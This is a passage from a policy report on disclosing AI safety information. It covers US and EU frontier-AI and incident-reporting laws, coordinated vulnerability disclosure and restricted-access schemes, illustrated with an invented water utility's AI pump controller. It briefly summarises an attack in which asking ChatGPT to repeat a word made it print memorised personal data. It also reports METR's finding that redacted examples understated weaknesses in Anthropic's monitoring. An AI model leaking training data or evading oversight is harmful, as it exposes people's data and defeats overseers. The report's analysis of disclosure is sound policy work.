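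The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers the most advanced models. Developers who follow it write a safety framework and a report on each model.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
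| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, but the EU has been able to enforce the duties behind it since 2 August 2026 |
| Reasons for removing material | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, compliance with other laws | The same | Keeping safety and security measures effective, protecting sensitive commercial information |
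| Who sees the full version | No official automatically | No official automatically | The EU's AI Office |
| Duty to explain removals to the public | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | The same | No |
| Duty to keep the full version | Five years | Five years | At least ten years |

The American rules are almost word for word the same. *California SB 53* (2025), in the AGORA archive of AI laws, requires a redaction to be "necessary" to protect one of the listed interests. The developer must describe the character of what it removed and justify the removal, but only to the extent that the reason for secrecy permits, so it can argue that even the explanation would be dangerous. Nobody in government automatically receives the full text, so an official would have to suspect something before asking for it.

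New York's RAISE Act was stronger when the governor first signed it in December 2025. That version required developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also required an independent auditor to check the protocols every year and publish a summary. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, dropped both requirements. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment lets the new office in charge of the law consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks.

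Under the European code, by contrast, the AI Office receives the full framework and model report, except for passages that national security laws oblige a developer to remove. The public gets a summary only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and nobody has to tell readers what it leaves out. European officials can therefore check redactions that the public may not know about. In the United States, the public can learn that something was redacted even though no official has checked the redaction. The original New York law would have allowed redactions in the public version while giving officials access.

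The European grounds are also narrower, since they don't include public safety in general. But both the European and Californian rules allow commercial secrecy as a reason, so readers need to know whether a developer removed a passage to stop attackers or competitors. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, hardware and training method, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications", and readers can't tell which reason applied to which detail. A proper description under SB 53 should give the reason for each removal.

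Developers can often avoid the American rule on explaining redactions, because large developers' transparency reports need only summarize their risk assessments and the results. A company that writes a short summary has removed nothing from a document, so it has nothing to explain. The rule matters more for the frameworks, especially in New York, where developers must describe their methods "in detail". The laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a summary that leaves out the worst result, but they exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

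The public version of Anthropic's 2026 risk report omits some passages. METR, an outside evaluation group, found that the withheld examples made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. A redaction can therefore improve a developer's image even if it is justified on security grounds. Lawmakers could require developers to state whether the missing passages would make the published conclusion look stronger or weaker, which would warn readers without describing any particular weakness.

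Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These state rules may not last, because a draft US Senate bill would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, September 2026).

None of the American laws would cover the pump controller, since training a model on one plant's readings takes a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations. The controller's supplier can leave anything out of its documentation unless the contract forbids it. The utility could still follow the better parts of these laws in its own documents. If it leaves out the breakdown of the detector's test results, it could state in a note that the four removed pages list the intrusions the detector missed, that the regulator has the full copy, and that the utility will review the decision on a fixed date.

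## Incident and vulnerability reports

Technical documents cover failures that testers anticipated. Incident reports cover failures that happened anyway, and vulnerability reports cover weaknesses found, ideally before they cause harm. Other operators need these reports most in the first days, while their own plants still have the same flaw, but that is also when the reports are most useful to attackers. A month's delay rarely matters for a register entry, but a warning that is a month late can allow a second failure, and one published a month too early can help attackers cause one.

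### From the first hour to the public summary

Suppose demand jumps on a hot July evening while the invented utility's hill reservoir is low, and the AI slows the wrong pumps. The separate limits protect the pumps from damage but don't maintain water pressure, so 30,000 customers have little or no water for three hours. An operator returns the pumps to manual control. Thirty-nine other plants use the same product.

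At first nobody knows whether the model made a mistake or an intruder falsified the sensor readings.

| When | What the utility knows | Who hears, and what |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Pressure has dropped and the AI's commands look wrong | Customers: the districts affected, and whether the water is safe to drink. Supplier: all the data |
| Day 1 | The cause is unclear and an intrusion is possible | Regulator and national cyber agency: a first report, marked as unconfirmed. The other 39 plants: run the pumps by hand when the reservoir is low |
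| Day 6 | The readings were genuine and the model chose badly | The same bodies and plants: the exact conditions that cause the fault. Customers: it was a software error, and the AI is switched off |
| Day 30 | A retrained model has passed its tests | All 40 plants: the update, with a date for installing it |
| Day 90 | 38 plants have updated and two have stopped using the AI | Regulator: confirmation from each plant |
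| Day 100 | No plant is still exposed | Everyone: what failed, for how long, how many people it affected and what has changed |

Customers learn within a week that the AI was at fault, and they don't need to know about the reservoir to complain or ask for compensation. But the withheld details are hard to keep secret. Anybody in town knows it was a hot evening in a dry month, and a local attacker could make a good guess at the rest.

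The plan also depends on the supplier being able to reach every plant. Suppose its contact details for four of the 39 are out of date, and each of these four has a 2% chance per week of the same failure occurring without an attack. Without a public warning, the expected number of failures among them is 0.08 a week. A public warning might prompt three of the four to act, but it would also inform attackers. If that adds three percentage points to the weekly risk at the fourth plant, the expected number still falls to 0.05, so the supplier should publish. If only one plant is unreachable and it would ignore a public warning too, publishing raises the expected number from 0.02 to 0.05.

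This calculation would give a different result for the utility's intrusion detector, whose blind spots do no harm until an intruder uses them. The pump controller will fail again on the next hot evening even if its flaw is kept secret. Suppliers should therefore warn operators faster and more widely about a model that fails by itself than about one that fails only under attack.

### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

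Security researchers have a standard process for disclosing flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker and keeps it confidential while the maker prepares a fix. The finder publishes the details when the fix is out or a deadline passes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, plus another 30 for users to install the fix if it is released in time. CERT/CC, an American coordination centre that passes reports between finders and makers, normally allows 45 days.

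The deadline for publicly disclosing a flaw exists because some makers would otherwise leave the flaw unrepaired for as long as nobody outside knew about it. The deadline also means that users sometimes learn of a flaw before they can fix it.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it names the maker and product within a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw. Companies that build on the product can then prepare for an update. That seems safe for a popular program, because people already assume it has undiscovered flaws. It would be riskier for a controller used in 40 waterworks, because attackers would learn from the notice which obscure product to buy and take apart.

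The procedure relies on the maker being able to repair the flaw, which may not be possible with a trained model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it abandon the task and print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published 90 days later. A company can quickly block that request, but Nasr and colleagues pointed out that the vulnerability remains because the model has still memorised the text. After 90 days, the finder of such a flaw may have to choose between publishing it when it is only partly repaired and waiting indefinitely.

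It can also be hard to know whom to tell, since jailbreaks often work on several developers' models and each model may be part of hundreds of other products. Telling only one developer leaves the others exposed when the details come out, but telling all of them makes a leak more likely. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a shared system for passing each report to every developer it might affect. The proposal mainly concerns general-purpose models. The pump controller has only one supplier, so it is clear whom to tell, but the supplier's security team might reject a report about a bad setting in a drought because no intruder is involved.

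An operator also needs to know when an AI flaw has been fixed. A software bug is fixed once the corrected version is running. But a retrained model may do better on the reported cases and worse on others, so the notice to operators should include the test results for both. Until then, the supplier can usually offer a workaround, such as the rule about running the pumps by hand.

### Whether publication brings attacks or fixes

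The measurements support both sides. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) counted attacks on honeypots, computers set up to attract intruders. When a software maker released a fix for a previously unknown flaw, attacks on that flaw jumped and then declined. Attackers can compare the program before and after an update to see what changed, so even an unexplained fix reveals information about the flaw. Attacks on flaws that were still secret rose slowly until publication.

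Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records from 11 million computers for attacks on software flaws that were not yet public. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by up to 100,000 times. Secrecy had failed to protect the few early victims, while publication exposed everyone who was slow to update. A waterworks that a foreign intelligence service has singled out is at more risk before disclosure, whereas one with an old controller connected to the internet is at more risk from the surge afterwards.

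There is also good evidence that publication speeds up repairs. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that once a flaw was public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. All of these studies concern ordinary software, and none measured anything like a flaw in a trained model. A quick fix is also less useful to a power company that can update its turbine controls only once a year.

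The time to react has also become much shorter. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, estimated that attackers took an average of 63 days after a fix was released to exploit the flaw in 2018 and 2019, and five days in 2023. Its estimates for later years are negative, meaning that on average the attacks came before the fix. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, found that 32% of those it added to its list in the first half of 2025 had been exploited on or before the day they became public, compared with about 24% in 2024.

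These figures count only flaws that attackers used, a small minority of those published, so they don't show how dangerous the average announcement is. They also predate AI models that can find serious flaws by the thousand, and the delay is unlikely to have grown since. An operator that first hears of a flaw from a public notice can no longer count on having weeks to respond, which strengthens the case for telling operators privately first. Keeping a flaw secret for long is harder to justify, because in about a third of VulnCheck's cases some attackers already knew about it.

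### CIRCIA and failures without an intruder

The main US law on such reports is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), enacted in March 2022. Covered organisations will have to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has happened, and ransom payments within 24 hours. The duty starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and then a target of May 2026, and the government set a new target of September, according to Poireault (2026) in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino (2026) in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a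 post by the law firm Wiley, notes that the final text is not public. The details below therefore come from the 2024 proposal and may change.

The proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to an industry estimate that Poireault quotes. It would include water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, according to AMWA, an association of large public water utilities, so the invented utility would easily qualify.

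An incident is reportable if it causes a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in a computer system, seriously affects the safety and resilience of operations, disrupts the organisation's business or services, or involves unauthorised access through a supplier or hosting company. The method of attack does not matter, so an intruder who cut off the water by feeding the pump controller false pressure readings would be covered, even though the pump software was never altered.

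The law generally doesn't cover a model that fails by itself, because it concerns events "without lawful authority". CISA explains in the proposal that an organisation that is certain of the cause has to report only if somebody acted unlawfully, while one that doesn't know the cause must report if it reasonably believes that the incident may have been unlawful. In the July example, the utility would have to report by day 3 or 4, because it still suspected an intruder. If its engineers had found the model's mistake on day 2, it would have had nothing to report. The agency would thus learn of a model's failure only if the operator was slow to explain it.

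The proposal also exempts events that someone causes in good faith at the owner's request. CISA's example is a contractor who misconfigures a device and causes an outage. The exemption would seem to cover a supplier that installs a badly retrained model at the utility's request.

The law also excludes near misses, because it requires an actual impact. CISA (2024) lists examples that would probably not count, such as malware that antivirus software quarantines before it runs, and an attack on a known flaw that staff detect and stop quickly. If an intruder had fed the pump controller false readings and the separate limits had blocked every bad command, the utility would probably owe no report unless the intruder's access was serious enough to count by itself. Yet the operators of the 39 other plants would badly want to know. CISA says the threshold is meant partly to keep it from being overwhelmed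 by trivial reports, but the exclusion also loses lessons that operators could learn with little harm done. CISA says it welcomes voluntary reports of near misses.

*Title 6—Domestic Security* of the U.S. Code exempts the reports from the federal Freedom of Information Act and from state and local open-records laws. CISA must remove the victim's identity before it shares information with operators or the public. Regulators may not take action against an organisation using information they learn solely from its report, unless they have agreed to accept the report as meeting their own reporting requirements. Courts can't admit the report as evidence, but this doesn't protect logs and other records the organisation would have kept anyway.

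These protections should make operators more candid. A utility can still tell its customers what happened, but if it chooses not to, the protections keep a city council or newspaper from getting the report. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6, Domestic Security*, the public would mostly see quarterly reports of aggregated, anonymous findings. Other federal agencies would see far more, because CISA must make the information available to them within 24 hours, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 6, Domestic Security*.

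Operators would benefit from warnings that arrive faster than the quarterly reports. CISA must review each report immediately and, if it points to a continuing threat, share anonymized warning signs and defensive measures. *CISA Seeks Input on CIRCIA, Proposed Rulemaking on Mandatory Cyber Incident Reporting*, from the water sector's warning network, WaterISAC, describes this as a way to prevent similar incidents elsewhere. CISA must also develop principles for when and how to share unpatched vulnerabilities, and these principles will largely determine whether the system does more good than harm.

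Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. According to Mascellino, CISA introduced a more detailed form on 9 November 2026 for reporting whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. None of these covers an AI model's own error, such as a pump model misjudging a drought.

Some utilities will also have to report the same facts several times. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how one incident can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own definition and deadline. In the first 72 hours, the few people filing these reports are often also trying to restore the service.

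### Two European duties

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to covering the July failure, because it concerns AI systems that do harm for any reason. The provider of a high-risk system must report a "serious incident", which Freshfields summarises as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes. European Commission (2025) lists them in its draft guidance: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) explains that the draft generally treats an incident as an unplanned deviation in how the system performs, so a failure can qualify even if nobody broke in.

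Under the EU AI Act, providers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, or 10 if someone may have died, according to Latham & Watkins. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that the reports go to national authorities. Article 73 doesn't require anyone to publish them.

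This duty is weaker than it appears for a waterworks. A three-hour loss of pressure is serious but hardly irreversible. The pump controller may not be high-risk, since the July 2026 amendments exclude AI that only optimises performance. The draft guidance also proposes that operators in sectors with equivalent reporting duties, such as those under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, report only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73 and everything else under the sector's rules. NIS2 covers accidental outages and requires a first warning within 24 hours, but those reports go to cybersecurity teams, so AI supervisors might never learn that three water companies had the same problem with one model.

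The postponement of the high-risk rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, did not cover Article 73. The article therefore formally applies, but it covers very little until those dates. Under the same European Union regulation, the Commission must write equivalent reporting requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028, so machinery will follow a separate route.

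Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, and up to 15 days for other harm. They then update the office every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If the utility's billing chatbot runs on such a model, the model's developer could have to report an incident even when the utility does not.

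The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital parts, from cameras to industrial controllers, including those already on the market. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. It must also tell affected users. This duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw, so the July failure would not trigger it, though an attacker's deliberate use of the same weakness might. Manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security.

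Before the law passed, dozens of security experts objected in an open letter that it would give governments a running list of unrepaired flaws, which spies could steal or misuse. The final version partly addresses this objection by collecting little information at first. The early warning mostly just reports that exploitation is happening, and the 72-hour notification has to describe only the general nature of the flaw and the exploit. The national team that receives a report can also delay passing it to other countries in exceptional cases. But governments still receive a list of affected products, and as the exploitation figures show, a product's name can be enough to prompt attackers to look for the flaw.

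| | CIRCIA (as proposed) | AI Act, Article 73 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | Final rule not yet published on 10 November | Formally applies, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 | Reporting duty applies since 11 September |
| Trigger | Unlawful cyber incident with a substantial effect | Serious harm from a high-risk AI system, whatever the cause | A flaw under active attack, or a severe security incident |
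| Who reports | Operator | Provider of the AI | Manufacturer |
| Deadline | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom payment | 15, 10 or 2 days | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report |
| Recipient | CISA | National authority | National cyber response team and ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency |
| What becomes public | Anonymous warnings and quarterly summaries | Nothing automatically | Flaws enter a public database after a fix, and authorities can warn the public sooner |

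Under these three rules, the operator of an American utility would not have to report an accidental pump failure to the federal government once it knew the cause. A similar failure in Europe might have to be reported under NIS2. A public buyer can close part of the gap with a contract that requires the supplier to report every failure of the model to all its customers, whether or not an intruder caused it.

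### Delay with the Attorney General's permission

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must also disclose material cyber incidents to their investors. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule gives them four business days after deciding that an incident is material to describe its nature, scope, timing and likely effect. They may leave out technical details that would hinder their response or repairs.

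The Attorney General can delay the whole disclosure by telling the SEC in writing that publishing it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances involving national security, the Attorney General can add up to another 60, for a maximum of 120 days.

At least two companies have disclosed such delays. AT&T learned in April 2024 that thieves had taken call and text records covering nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and AT&T disclosed the theft on 12 July, 84 days after learning of it. F5, which makes equipment that manages network traffic, discovered on 9 August 2025 that state-backed hackers had long-term access to its systems. They had taken source code and information about flaws that F5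 had not yet fixed. The department approved a delay on 12 September, and F5 disclosed the breach and released updates on 15 October.

The F5 delay has the clearer justification. Announcing the theft in August would have told every other attacker that valuable flaws existed, while customers had no update to install. AT&T's customers had nothing to install either, but they might have wanted to know that someone had a record of whom they called. Neither company's filing gave the department's reasoning, so outsiders can't judge whether the risk was to an investigation, to particular people or to something else. The rule still has advantages over an open-ended secrecy claim, because a named official outside the company decides, the delay has an end date, and readers later learn that it happened.

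The rule wouldn't cover the July failure. Most American waterworks belong to cities and have no shareholders, and one plant's pump trouble is unlikely to be material to a large supplier. But the same design could also work for a regulator that supervises utilities. The regulator could let a utility postpone its public summary for 30 days at a time, up to a fixed limit, and require the summary to state how long the delay lasted.

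### Crash reports without the story

Since 2021, the American road-safety agency, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes that happen while an automated driving system or an advanced driver-assistance system is in use or within 30 seconds of its use. Under the June 2025 version of the requirement, companies must report the most serious crashes within five days and less serious ones in a monthly batch. NHTSA publishes the reports in a table that lists the company, vehicle, date, road conditions, speed and any injuries.

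A company can claim that three items in its reports to NHTSA are confidential business information: the version of the driving software, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. NHTSA still receives these items but redacts them in the public table. Tesla routinely claimed confidentiality for its narratives through 2025, while the robotaxi operator Waymo generally left its own public.

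The withheld fields are the ones a reader most needs. A row may show that a car moving at 15 miles per hour hit a cyclist at night, but not whether the cyclist ran a red light or the car failed to detect them. Without the answer about design conditions, a reader also can't tell whether the company was using its system outside the conditions it was designed for. Companies withhold this information for commercial reasons. Waymo's practice suggests that they could tolerate disclosing it, though a narrative may reveal more about some companies than others.

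The crash counts don't make up for the missing accounts of what happened. NHTSA warns that the data don't include the miles each fleet has driven, so a company with more crashes may simply have more cars. Some companies also learn of crashes automatically from their vehicles while others depend on customers' complaints, which makes the companies with better detection look worse.

An accident record for AI at utilities could avoid these problems by replacing the free narrative with a few questions that the utility must answer publicly. For the July failure, the utility would have to report how many people lost supply and for how long, whether an intruder, another person or the model caused the failure, whether an operator overrode the AI, and whether the fault is fixed. The record should also give the number of hours the AI had been running that year. The full narrative, with the reservoir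 level and the model version, would go to the regulator and to other operators of the product. None of the public answers would help anyone repeat the failure.

### Sharing without names

The voluntary schemes rely on anonymity rather than omitted fields. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the American government, started an AI incident-sharing scheme in October 2024, with more than 15 companies taking part in the wider project. Organisations report attacks on AI systems or failures, and MITRE removes identifying details before sharing the reports with a trusted group of contributors. The scheme builds on ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI, which includes case studies of real and simulated attacks. The public can therefore learn the general methods, while the trusted group learns about recent incidents.

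This fills some of the gap that infrastructure companies had complained about that year. But the scheme is voluntary, and companies have much more reason to submit an interesting attack they stopped than an embarrassing failure, so its contents can't show how common any kind of failure is.

Anonymity is also harder to achieve for infrastructure than for office software, because the details of a report can identify the operator even after its name is removed. A report about a chatbot that leaked a customer's data could have come from thousands of companies, but a report about an outage involving AI pump control at a utility with 400,000 customers and a hill reservoir could have come from only one, and anyone could match it to news coverage of the outage.

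One remedy is to publish a detail only if it applies to at least five operators. The account of the July failure could state that it happened at a water utility, that the model chose bad pump settings when demand rose quickly, and that an operator took over. It would leave out the size of the town and the date. If fewer than five utilities use AI for their pumps, even these details would be too specific to publish, and the supplier should contact the utilities directly, without a written account that might leak. The rule would leave the least public information about the sectors where AI is newest and operators have the least experience to draw on.

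## Restricted access, and how withheld information is checked

Governments and security teams already run schemes that let vetted people or bodies, such as regulators and cleared inspectors, see information under conditions when it would be too risky to publish. These schemes can fail by leaking information or by excluding people who have a good reason to see it, though the public usually hears only about the leaks.

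### Four ways to share with some readers

The Traffic Light Protocol is the simplest scheme. The sender of a security warning gives it a coloured label that shows how far recipients may share it. Red is for the named recipients only. Under amber, they may tell colleagues and clients who need to know, while strict amber excludes clients. Green allows sharing within a wider community, such as all water utilities, but not on a public website. Clear sets no limit. In the invented July failure, the supplier could send the other 39 plants the workaround labelled green and the exact fault conditions labelled strict amber.

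Nobody needs a clearance or a contract to send or receive a labelled warning, so it can go out within the hour. But the label has no legal force. If a recipient forwards a message labelled red, the sender may stop writing to them, and that is often the only penalty. The label also can't override an open-records law, which matters for a city-owned waterworks.

American law protects some files much more firmly. Under the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme, which Congress created in 2002, a company can voluntarily give CISA details of its weaknesses. Once CISA accepts them, officials can't release them under federal or state open-records laws, regulators can't use them against the company, and opponents can't use them in civil lawsuits. Officials and contractors may read them if they are trained and need them for security work. An official who knowingly leaks a file risks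 up to a year in prison.

Santa Clara County in California tried to use this programme to withhold a digital map of its land parcels, which it had been selling. After a free-speech group requested the map under the state's open-records law, the county got the map accepted as protected information and argued that it could no longer release it. A California appeals court ruled against the county in 2009 because the law behind the programme restricts people who receive a file from the government, not whoever submitted it. The water utility therefore couldn't withhold its test report by sending CISA a copy.

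The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power lines and gas pipelines, restricts access to engineering and design details that would help somebody plan an attack, but not to a facility's general location. Outsiders, such as researchers or companies planning a power station, can apply for the details if they identify themselves, give a reason and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

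FERC has protected some information too little and some too much. In March 2014 the Wall Street Journal reported on an internal FERC analysis that found that losing nine particular substations on a hot day could black out the country from coast to coast. The newspaper didn't name the nine, but the Energy Department's inspector general concluded that FERC should have classified some of the material from the start. The public used to be able to read redacted notices of the penalties that utilities paid for breaking cybersecurity rules. FERC's staff proposed in 2019 to name the utilities as well, but in 2020 staff decided to restrict the notices completely. A utility's customers have a strong interest in knowing that it broke the rules, and once the utility has fixed the problem, an attacker gains little from knowing.

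About 15,000 US chemical plants had to describe their worst possible accident, including how far a toxic cloud would travel and how many people lived within that distance. The Environmental Protection Agency planned to put these scenarios online, but the FBI and the chemical industry objected that terrorists could use them to rank plants by likely deaths. Congress blocked the online release with a 1999 law, and rules issued in 2000 put paper copies in at least 50 federal reading rooms. Anyone with photo identification can read them and take notes, but not make copies. Each visitor may see the scenarios for ten plants a month, plus those for plants near their home or work.

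At ten plants a month, one person would need 125 years to read all 15,000 scenarios, while a resident worried about the local plant needs one visit. Fifty people could finish in two and a half years, so the limit only slows down a determined group. The reading room does hinder the kind of collating that AI models now do in hours, since the scenarios have to be read in person. But it doesn't protect against an attacker who has already chosen a plant. A reading room would therefore suit a list of which waterworks use AI much better than one waterworks' test report.

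| Scheme | Who gets in | What readers may do | When it ends | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Light Protocol | Anyone the sender chooses | Pass it on as far as the colour allows | When the sender relaxes the label | No penalty for forwarding, and labels outlast the danger |
| Protected critical infrastructure information | Trained officials and contractors with a security need | Use it to protect infrastructure, not to regulate or sue | Only if the company gives up protection or CISA finds that the information was already public | Regulators can't act on what they read |
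| FERC's energy-infrastructure data | Approved applicants who sign an agreement | Use it for the purpose they stated | After five years at most, unless FERC renews it | Leaks, and restriction of whole documents |
| Chemical reading rooms | Anyone with photo identification | Read and take notes, within a monthly limit | No date, but a plant can publish its own scenario | Long journeys for residents, and no barrier for someone with one target |

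### What designating AI as critical infrastructure would add

The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including water and energy. In August 2026 ARI asked the president to add AI, meaning the organisations whose main purpose is to build and run AI systems, along with their data centres and chips. A lead agency would coordinate with the industry, help set security standards and identify the companies whose failure would do the most damage. Intelligence agencies would assess threats to the sector and share what the law allows. AI companies would also have to report cyber incidents under CIRCIA.

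Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, writes that members of a designated sector can get government help with incident response, security software and real-time threat intelligence, often for free. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson he expected a turf war over which agency would lead, and thought frontier models might come under an existing sector, such as information technology, instead of a new one.

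Most of these changes would affect what officials and companies tell each other, and the public would get no new documents. The government would probably restrict the list of the most important companies, because it would interest attackers. Little would change for the invented waterworks, which is already in the water sector and isn't an AI company, though its supplier might have to report attacks that it can now keep secret. The proposal would help disclosure mainly by giving somebody in government the job of passing on warnings about models that several sectors share.

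### Inspectors with a right to look

Under all of these schemes, someone decides what to withhold, and someone else needs to check that decision. The EU's AI Act gives this job to national supervisors called market surveillance authorities. Article 74 entitles them to a high-risk system's full documentation and the data the provider used to train and test it. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and the documents and tests were not enough to tell. For police, border and asylum systems, the supervisor must be the data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence.

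Under Article 78 of the EU AI Act, police, immigration and asylum agencies that are the providers of their own AI systems keep the technical documentation on their premises. The supervisor can see it immediately on request or obtain a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance may read it. Because copies can leave the premises, the documents' protection depends mostly on the clearance requirement. When a police force buys a system from a company, the company keeps the documentation and the premises rule doesn't apply.

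This is a stronger check than any of the American schemes because the agency can't refuse the inspector, but it could still fail. A small country may have only two or three cleared inspectors. Supervisors can request only strictly necessary data and must delete it when they no longer need it, so an inspector who returns three years later may have nothing to compare the new documents with. Article 78 doesn't require a supervisor to tell the public that an inspection took place. Publishing a yearly count of inspections and the faults found would reveal nothing about any system.

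Nobody can judge yet how well this will work, because the duties on police systems do not start until December 2027. The *EU AI Act* (2024) does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Requests, judges and legislators

In the United States, anyone can ask a federal agency for a record under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency may refuse on nine grounds, which cover classified information, trade secrets, police techniques and law enforcement records whose release could endanger someone's life, among other things. Since 2016, agencies have generally been able to refuse only if they can also foresee harm from the release. They must still release any part of the record that they can reasonably separate from the sensitive part.

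When a requester sues over withheld documents, the burden is on the agency to justify its refusal, usually in an index that describes each document and gives the reason for withholding it. The judge can also read the documents without the requester or their lawyer present. Congress extended this power to classified records in 1974, over President Ford's veto, after the Supreme Court had ruled that judges couldn't question a document's classification.

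The Supreme Court has also limited how broadly agencies can interpret the grounds for withholding records. Glen Milner, a Washington State resident, asked the Navy for maps showing how far an explosion at a local ammunition store would reach. The Navy relied on an exemption for internal personnel rules, which lower courts had expanded to cover material that might help lawbreakers. In 2011 the Court rejected that reading and left the Navy to try other exemptions. To withhold a record that might help an attacker, an agency must therefore show that the record falls under an exemption Congress enacted.

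Private review by a judge works less well for AI records than for most others. The judge hears only the agency's account of the document, and judges usually defer to officials on national security. If the document lists the camera angles at which a face-matching app fails, the judge can't easily tell whether an impostor could find the same angles by testing a similar product for an afternoon. A court-appointed expert could, but judges seldom appoint one. The requester also has to know what to ask for, and an agency can sometimes refuse to confirm that a record exists.

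Legislators are the most important outside readers of information about military AI. The US defence act for 2025 requires the Pentagon to report to Congress's defence committees each year, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Officials can put the sensitive parts in a classified annex, which members and their few cleared staff read in secure rooms. Members can then question officials, delay funding or change the law, but they can't explain their actions to voters when the reasons are classified.

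A surveillance case shows how much that restriction matters, because facts that members of Congress could already read in 2011 had much more effect once voters knew them. In May of that year Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, warned the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. He couldn't say more, and Congress renewed the powers that week. Two years later Edward Snowden's leak revealed that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and in 2015 Congress ended that programme.

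### Counts and expiry dates

A count of hidden entries lets outsiders notice that something has changed without learning what. The White House already requires such a count for secret AI systems with waived safeguards. But if an agency updates the count weekly, and it rises from three to four just after a drone company wins a contract, a reader can guess what the fourth system is. An annual figure for the whole agency avoids this.

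Under American patent law, the government can order an inventor to keep an invention secret for up to a year at a time, and it discloses how many orders are in force. The total has been above 5,000 for years, because officials renew nearly all of the orders and lift only a few dozen in a typical year. The yearly limit has therefore done little to end secrecy, although outsiders can at least see this from the count. A better rule would end a restriction automatically unless somebody other than the original official gave a written reason to continue it.

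Withholding information for a fixed number of years also works badly for AI systems. The list of intrusions that the water utility's detector missed stays sensitive for as long as the utility runs that version or a successor that misses the same intrusions, which could be 18 months or ten years. The utility could promise to publish the list once it has replaced the detector and a test shows that the new one catches those intrusions, with a review every two years in case it never replaces the detector.

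### What METR concluded from the private version

A recent case shows that someone who reads unpublished material can reach a different judgement from the public. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives a low rating to the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims that their makers did not intend. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised this rating because of uncertainty following incidents in cybersecurity tests, but said its arguments probably still supported "very low".

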